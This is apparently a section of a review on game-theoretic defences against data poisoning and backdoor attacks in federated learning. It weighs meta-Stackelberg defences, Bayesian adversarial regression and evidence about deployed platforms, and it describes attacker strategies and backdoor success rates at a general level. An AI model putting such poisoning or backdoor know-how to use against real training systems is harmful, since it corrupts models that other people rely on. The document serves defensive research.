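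During real training, the server adapts its policy over the first 50 to 100 rounds. It has no access to the clients' data and so cannot measure its reward directly. Li and colleagues have it estimate the reward from artificial images, guessed backdoor patterns and images that it reconstructs from the clients' updates. This reconstruction is the same kind of attack that a semi-honest server carries out in the privacy game. Li and colleagues argue that blurring the reconstructed images protects the clients, but clients that joined to keep their data private might not find this sufficient. The server also could not use this method with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

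### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm comes within ε of a "first-order" equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², with a number of samples per iteration proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε requires about 64 times as many samples in total. At a first-order equilibrium, neither player can expect a significant improvement based on the slopes of the payoffs. But a payoff can also be flat at a minimum, so a first-order equilibrium need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium.

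The proof assumes that the server's reward is a negative multiple of the attacker's, plus a constant, in every situation and for every type. This makes the game zero-sum apart from the units in which each player measures its reward. The assumption removes the same second-derivative term as in the data poisoning game. At the attacker's best response, the slope of its reward is zero, and so is the slope of any multiple of it, so the server can ignore how the attacker's response will change.

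The assumption holds for an attacker that only wants a high average loss, but it generally fails for a backdoor attacker. Suppose two updates leave accuracy on ordinary inputs the same, but one makes the backdoor work 10% of the time and the other 90%. The attacker's reward differs while the server's stated reward, −F, stays the same, so one reward cannot be a negative multiple of the other. Pan and colleagues claimed that backdoors satisfy the assumption, but the 2024 paper makes the claim only for general poisoning. The theorem therefore does not cover the attacks for which separate rewards matter most. The experiments used simulated backdoor patterns, which suggests that the server's reward there did include the backdoor, but even then the assumption could fail if the attacker and the server both want accuracy.

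Another condition, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, requires the slope of a payoff to be steep wherever the payoff is far below its maximum, so that an algorithm climbing the slope can't get stuck on a minor peak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for the condition in this setting and rely on earlier experiments that support it. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that estimates some second derivatives of the server's reward, but the experiments use Reptile, a faster method that omits them.

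A separate result bounds how much the server's reward can differ between the simulated attacks and a new one. The bound depends on how much the probabilities of entire training histories differ under the two. Two attacks that always send slightly different updates can be as far apart as possible on this measure, even if their effects are similar. The bound is then at least as large as the greatest possible total reward, so it guarantees nothing.

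### Results with and without adaptive attackers

Li and colleagues tested two main versions of the defence. The simpler one, meta-RL, is pre-trained only against attackers that follow fixed methods, so this training is not a game. The other, meta-SG, is pre-trained against attackers that learn to respond.

The most detailed comparison uses meta-RL. A hundred clients trained a classifier on the CIFAR10 photographs for 500 rounds, and the table shows average accuracy followed by the backdoor's success rate:

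| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8%, 10.0% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 70.5%, 10.0% |
| General poisoning and a backdoor | 31.0%, 82.2% | 68.2%, 2.7% | 69.5%, 0.3% |
| General poisoning and a backdoor split among clients | 11.2%, 18.2% | 60.3%, 84.2% | 69.3%, 21.4% |

Meta-RL was only slightly better than the combined defence against the first mixed attack, but much better against the second, where each malicious client planted part of the backdoor pattern. These results support adjusting several defences together, but they are not evidence for the Stackelberg model, because the simulated attackers did not respond to the server.

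Meta-SG provides better evidence for the model. On handwritten digits, it held the success rate of a backdoor attacker trained by reinforcement learning to 21.0%, compared with 99.0% under Krum. In tests of general poisoning by attackers that learn, meta-SG adapted quickly, while meta-RL adapted slowly on the digits and failed to adapt on the photographs. But meta-SG's simulation included attackers that learn and meta-RL's did not, so its advantage may come partly from that difference. However, meta-SG also handled a fixed poisoning method that its simulation had not included.

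Meta-SG was less reliable when the server had less information. When the server did not have the backdoor pattern used on the photographs, the backdoor succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Reconstructing images and patterns from the updates lowered that rate considerably. The defence also needs representative data. Under a general poisoning attack, meta-SG reached 89.5% average accuracy when it started with 100 genuine digit images, but only 69.0% with 20.

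The defence needed both pre-training and adaptation. Under the same poisoning attack, a pre-trained policy without adaptation reached 61.3% accuracy on digits and 12.8% on photographs, where guessing gives 10%. A policy adapted from a random start reached 41.3% on digits and 37.6% on photographs. The pre-trained policy, an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game, was therefore a poor defence by itself, probably because the simulation used artificial data and 10 clients instead of 100.

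In several of the tests with learning attackers, Li and colleagues trained the attacker before the first round, against the server's policy before adaptation. The server then adapted to the attacker, but the attacker did not retrain against the adapted defence. In the equilibrium, the attacker responds to the adapted policy, so a stricter test would let it keep learning during federated training.

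## Unknown payoffs and untested predictions

In the two-by-two cost game, a defender that commits to defending slightly more than two thirds of the time deters the attacker and loses about 0.067. The two-thirds threshold follows from the attacker's cost of 0.4, which a real defender would have to guess.

### The price of a wrong guess

The cost of 0.4 is the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what a success is worth to the attacker. A defender might correctly estimate that compromising enough vehicles costs $2,000 and assume that a success is worth $5,000. If a success is really worth $20,000, the true ratio is 0.1.

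A defence that is on two thirds of the time lets 40% of attacks succeed, so an attacker with a cost of 0.1 always attacks. The defender then loses about 0.467, as it would against a saboteur, instead of the 0.3 it would lose by always defending. The table shows the defender's loss for three commitments and three true costs:

| Commitment | Cost 0.4 | Cost 0.35 | Cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend slightly more than 2/3 of the time | 0.067 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
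| Defend slightly more than 3/4 of the time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| Always defend | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A small error in the defender's estimate of the attack cost can do as much harm as a large one, because the attacker either never attacks or always attacks. If the defender assumes a cost of 0.4 and the true cost is 0.35, its loss rises sevenfold. If it assumes 0.35 and the true cost is 0.4, it loses only 0.008 more than necessary. A defender that is unsure of the cost should therefore assume a value below its best estimate.

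Let π be the probability that the cost is 0.1 and not 0.4. The expected losses are

$$\text{defend 2/3 of the time:}\quad 0.067(1-\pi)+0.467\pi=0.067+0.4\pi$$

$$\text{always defend:}\quad 0.1(1-\pi)+0.3\pi=0.1+0.2\pi$$

Committing to defend in two thirds of rounds gives a lower expected loss than always defending only if π is below 1/6. No commitment between these two has a lower expected loss than both, because the expected loss changes linearly between them. The threshold of 1/6 is c_D/Δ, because defending in one more round adds c_D to the defender's loss whoever the attacker is, but subtracts Δ only if the attacker attacks anyway.

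The defender can guarantee its security level of −0.3 by always defending, without knowing attackers' payoffs. But it must know its own losses. If a new attack succeeded against the defended system half the time instead of 20% of the time, a defender that always defends would lose up to 0.6.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

A defender that is unsure of the attacker's payoffs can treat them as random. In a Bayesian game, the attacker knows its own type, but the defender knows only the probability of each type, called the prior.

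If the defender in the cost game considers every cost between 0.3 and 0.5 equally likely, its best commitment is to defend five sixths of the time. This deters even an attacker with the lowest cost in the range, and the defender loses 0.083. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6, its best commitment is always to defend. The average cost is 0.4 in both cases, but a defender that planned for the average would face an attack half the time and lose about 0.267. When the prior is wide enough, the Bayesian strategy is the same as the security strategy.

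Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to a learner that predicts a number from data which an adversary can partly control. In the version with squared errors, the two players minimise

$$\text{learner:}\quad \sum_i c_i\,(w^\top\bar x_i-y_i)^2+\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{adversary:}\quad \sum_i d_i\,(w^\top\bar x_i-z_i)^2+\sum_i\lVert\bar x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

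Here w is the learner's model, x_i is the original record and x̄_i is the altered one. y_i is the correct answer, and z_i is the answer the adversary wants. The weights d_i measure how much the adversary cares about each record, and the learner knows only their prior distribution. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type of adversary changes the records in the way that serves it best, and the learner minimises its average loss over all types.

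In an example with one record, the record has the value 1, the model multiplies it by 1, and an adversary wants the prediction to be 0. The adversary's best altered value is 1/(1 + d). If the weight d is equally likely to be 0 or 3, the learner will receive either 1 or 0.25. A learner that planned for the average weight of 1.5 would expect 0.4, which neither type of adversary would send.

Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which such a game has a unique equilibrium. According to *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021), those conditions cover only squared errors, and the accompanying algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge. The 2021 paper extends the uniqueness result to other smooth, convex costs and gives algorithms with guarantees for two special cases, including one where the prior has finitely many types. But neural network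 losses aren't convex, so the results don't apply to most federated training. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Loiseau and Roussillon, 2021) studies a similar uncertainty about attackers who try to evade a classifier, and lets the defender choose any classifier.

The harder problem is choosing the prior. In the regression game, the prior covers how much the adversary cares about each record, but the learner is assumed to know which answers the adversary wants. The meta-Stackelberg defence has a broader prior, which also covers attackers' aims and methods. Li and colleagues accept that a real attacker may not match any type in the prior, but they assume it will resemble one. These types have only two aims, general poisoning and targeted misclassification, and none loses anything by attacking, so the prior includes no attacker that a good defence would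 deter. When the server knows neither the number of malicious clients nor their methods, Li and colleagues have it prepare for the worst case based on a rough estimate, which moves the defence back towards minimax.

### Learning the attacker's response

A defender that meets the same attacker many times can try several policies and keep the best. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) develops such a method for a server that accepts two reports if they are close enough to each other. The server knows its own payoff but not the attacker's.

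The difficulty is that the server cannot measure the error of its estimates, because it doesn't know the true value. It can only count how often it accepts the reports. But for each threshold η and acceptance probability P, the game of coding has a formula for the largest error an attacker can cause. Every attacker that prefers larger errors will cause exactly that error, whatever its other preferences, so the server can work out the error from the acceptance rate:

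1. The server picks n + 1 evenly spaced thresholds between a lower limit a and an upper limit b.
2. It publishes each threshold for k rounds and counts the accepted pairs of reports.
3. It converts each acceptance rate into an error with the formula and calculates its own payoff.
4. It keeps the threshold with the highest estimated payoff.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the server's payoff at the chosen threshold is within λ of the best in the range, provided that

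$$n>(b-a)\max\left\{\frac{2L}{\lambda},\frac1d\right\},\qquad k>\frac{8\ell^2}{\lambda^2}\ln\frac{2(n+1)}{\delta}$$

Here ℓ limits how fast the server's payoff changes with the acceptance probability, and L limits how fast it changes with the threshold. The payoff may also jump at some thresholds, as long as the jumps are at least d apart.

These conditions can require a very long trial. In the earlier example with the server's payoff 25P − E and thresholds from 2 to 8, ℓ is about 40 and L about 1.25. To come within 1 point of the best payoff (about 10) with 95% probability, the server must test 17 thresholds for about 83,500 rounds each, or 1.4 million rounds in total. A blockchain service that reports prices around the clock might reach that number, but the federated experiments described so far ran for at most a few hundred rounds. The bound is conservative, so fewer rounds may be enough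 in practice.

A second algorithm saves time by dropping a threshold once its estimated payoff is clearly below the highest estimate. In the example, it would drop the strictest threshold after about 2,600 rounds. The proof allows for only one possible error per dropped threshold, but the algorithm checks after every round, so a sound guarantee would need a somewhat wider margin.

The server also needs values for L and d before it starts. Both depend on how the attacker responds to each threshold, and therefore on the payoff that the server is assumed not to know. The server must know the distribution of the honest worker's errors as well.

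The most restrictive assumption, which VISTA also makes, is that the attacker does not plan ahead. An attacker that did plan ahead could send absurd reports at every threshold except the one it prefers, and the server would conclude that the others are useless and adopt that one. This would hardly matter in the example, where the server would get 9.9 instead of 10.1, but in the version with lists of two numbers it would get 10.25 instead of 14.40. A clumsy attacker is less of a problem if it behaves the same way throughout. The formula gives the largest possible error for each acceptance rate, so such an attacker can do no more damage than the server estimates, apart from sampling error.

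Akbarinodehi and colleagues prove their results but do not test them experimentally. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) describe a later version that also counts the payoff the server loses while learning. They also remove one assumption by proving that an attacker gains nothing from tailoring its errors to the true value.

Learning is less attractive in the two-by-two cost game. A defender could start by always defending and reduce its rate until attacks begin. With an attack cost of 0.4, this saves at most 0.033 per round. If the defense rate falls just below two thirds, the attacker attacks, and the defender loses 0.367 more in that round than it would by always defending, which cancels the savings of eleven rounds. The defender must also notice the attack, and a successful backdoor is less obvious than a rejected report.

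### What researchers measured

The table compares the payoffs in the main models with the experiments or calculations that support them.

| Model | Measured | Assumed | Simulated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle game (Sagduyu and colleagues) | Attack success with and without defence | Both costs | Always attacks, so it never weighs the cost |
| FedGame (Jia and colleagues) | Backdoor success, accuracy, clients' scores | Relative weights in the objective | Close to the model, but has to estimate its scores |
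| Digit backdoors (Kallas and colleagues) | Success and accuracy for each pair of actions | 90% accuracy limit, no costs | As in the model, within a fixed list of actions |
| Spam filters (Brückner and colleagues) | Filtering of real email | Importance of messages, cost of changing them | As in the model; a second test used real senders |
| Privacy game (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing; the bounds come from formulas | Preference weights, cost of spying | None in the published example |
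| Competing firms (Dorner and colleagues) | Damage from added noise | Money value of rivals' errors | Fixes its noise level in advance |
| StratFL (Twarakavi and Nadendla) | Losses of the models | Weight on staying hidden | Takes the same action at all its clients |
| Meta-Stackelberg (Li and colleagues) | Losses of the models | List of types, no cost of attacking | In several tests, stops learning before the defence adapts |

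The researchers did not measure what an attack costs the attacker or what a success is worth to the attacker in any of these models. They can measure success rates by running the attack on their own computers, but costs and motives depend on real attackers outside the laboratory. Only the spam study tested its predictions on real adversaries.

For this reason, the experiments mostly test the defence rather than the game's predictions. Sagduyu and colleagues show that their relabelling method lowers the attack's success rate, but they do not show that attackers attack with probability c_D/Δ, or that they would stop attacking if the attack cost became high.

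### Evidence about deployed systems

Even the success rates may be wrong for real federations. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) raised the question of how well poisoning attacks would work in production federated learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to it in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, where they reviewed software platforms and ran new simulations.

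Eleven of the 14 platforms they reviewed list no defence against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, and two of those also offer a related rule. Several of the 14 are only simulators, and a list of features does not show which ones an operator has switched on. The absence of a defence is also weak evidence about payoffs. In the cost game, a defender leaves the system undefended either when attacks are too expensive to be likely or when attacks are common but the defence costs more than it saves.

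Chen and colleagues argue that many experiments give the attacker too much power. Some let a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round, while a real server picks clients at random. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must control about 70 of them to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. They also calculate that any single client has a 0.001% chance of being picked in five particular rounds in a row. But an attacker with ten clients has at least one picked in about 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. The argument also doesn't apply to a consortium of four hospitals, where every member normally takes part in every round.

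In their simulations, the attacker controlled between 1% and 10% of the clients. Selection was random, the data were uneven, and clients differed in computing power and connections. The server used plain averaging. They measured a backdoor by its average success rate over the last tenth of training, instead of the usual success rate in the final round.

Under idealised conditions, several of the six attacks tested worked almost perfectly on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, the results varied widely. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others did poorly at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, also tabular, an attack succeeded at one share of malicious clients, but accuracy collapsed at the same share, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. More malicious clients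 did not always make an attack stronger.

An inflated success rate can change a game's equilibrium. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time in an idealised experiment but only 30% of the time in a deployed system. With an attack cost of 0.4, the attacker has no reason to attack the deployed system even when it is undefended. A defender that relied on the 80% figure would still defend two thirds of the time.

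The study by Chen and colleagues changes participation, data and equipment together, so the results do not show which of the three weakens the attacks. They limit malicious clients to 10%, arguing that breaking into many devices is expensive, but they do not measure the price. They also say that practical attackers should never magnify their updates because this harms accuracy, but in the FedGame experiments magnified updates hardly affected accuracy.

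Data on how often attacks occur are harder to interpret. To show that persistent attackers are a serious threat, Twarakavi and Nadendla cite a magazine's count of 16,200 AI-driven incidents in 2025, with 55% aimed at healthcare and finance. Federated learning is common in both sectors, but the figure covers cyberattacks in general, so it can't be used as the probability that a client poisons an update.

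### Attackers who do not fit the model

Some attackers do not weigh costs and benefits. The Register's *Boffins use HOT maths MODELS to predict spam of the future* (2013) quotes a man from the security publication Virus Bulletin who doubted that game theory would add much to spam filters. He said it might work if all spammers tried to improve their delivery rates, but in practice they send millions of messages with little apparent thought about delivery.

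If sending is almost free, spammers are in the part of the cost game where the attacker always attacks, and the zero-sum prediction is correct there. If spammers also do not adapt, an equilibrium strategy is too cautious. In the first game where the server chooses between the median and the average, its equilibrium strategy loses 4.2 to an attacker who always sends crude updates, while always using the median loses only 1. But if the attacker later switches to stealth, the loss under the median rises to 5. Brückner and colleagues' results on real email suggest that training a filter to expect strategic senders can help, although such training might also help for other reasons.

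The best commitment also depends on the number of attackers. Suppose several attackers act independently and their damage adds up, while the defender's cost stays the same. Always defending is then better than defending two thirds of the time if the expected number of attackers with a cost of 0.1 is above 1/6. With ten potential attackers, a 2% chance of each being an attacker with that cost is enough. A commitment that makes sense against one known attacker can therefore be too risky in an open federation.

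Independent attackers may also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues treat all the malicious clients as one player, whose objective combines backdoor success with damage to the model. If a saboteur and a backdoor attacker actually act independently, the saboteur may ruin the model that the backdoor attacker needs someone to deploy.

### A fair comparison

Testing whether a non-zero-sum model leads to better defences requires an experiment that changes only the payoffs. Großhans and colleagues compared Bayesian, Nash and minimax strategies with ordinary regression, which is the right kind of comparison. Others, such as those between spam filters and between Lu and colleagues' poisoning attacks, also changed the attacks.

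A test in federated learning could proceed as follows:

1. The researchers fix one list of defences and one list of attacks, including the option not to attack. They run every combination several times with random participation, and record accuracy, backdoor success, and any influence that honest clients lose.
2. They decide how to combine these results and the cost of defence into the defender's loss before they calculate any strategy.
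3. They calculate the zero-sum strategy from this loss alone, and the non-zero-sum strategy from the same loss and an estimate of the attacker's payoff.
4. They fix each defence, including any rule by which it adapts, and let new attackers train against it until they stop improving. Some of these attackers have different payoffs from the estimate, some are saboteurs, and some never adapt.
5. They report the defender's loss separately for each kind of attacker.

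The last step prevents the choice of attackers from determining the result. In the cost game, the non-zero-sum commitment does better than always defending if 10% of the attackers have a cost of 0.1, but worse if 30% do.

The operator could make the estimate in the third step by paying professional testers for each successful attack. Recording the hours and money they spend would give a first measure of how much time and money an attack takes, and raising the reward would show how much more effort they put in. Their behaviour would still be a poor guide to how many outsiders want to attack, because the testers risk neither prosecution nor expulsion from the federation.
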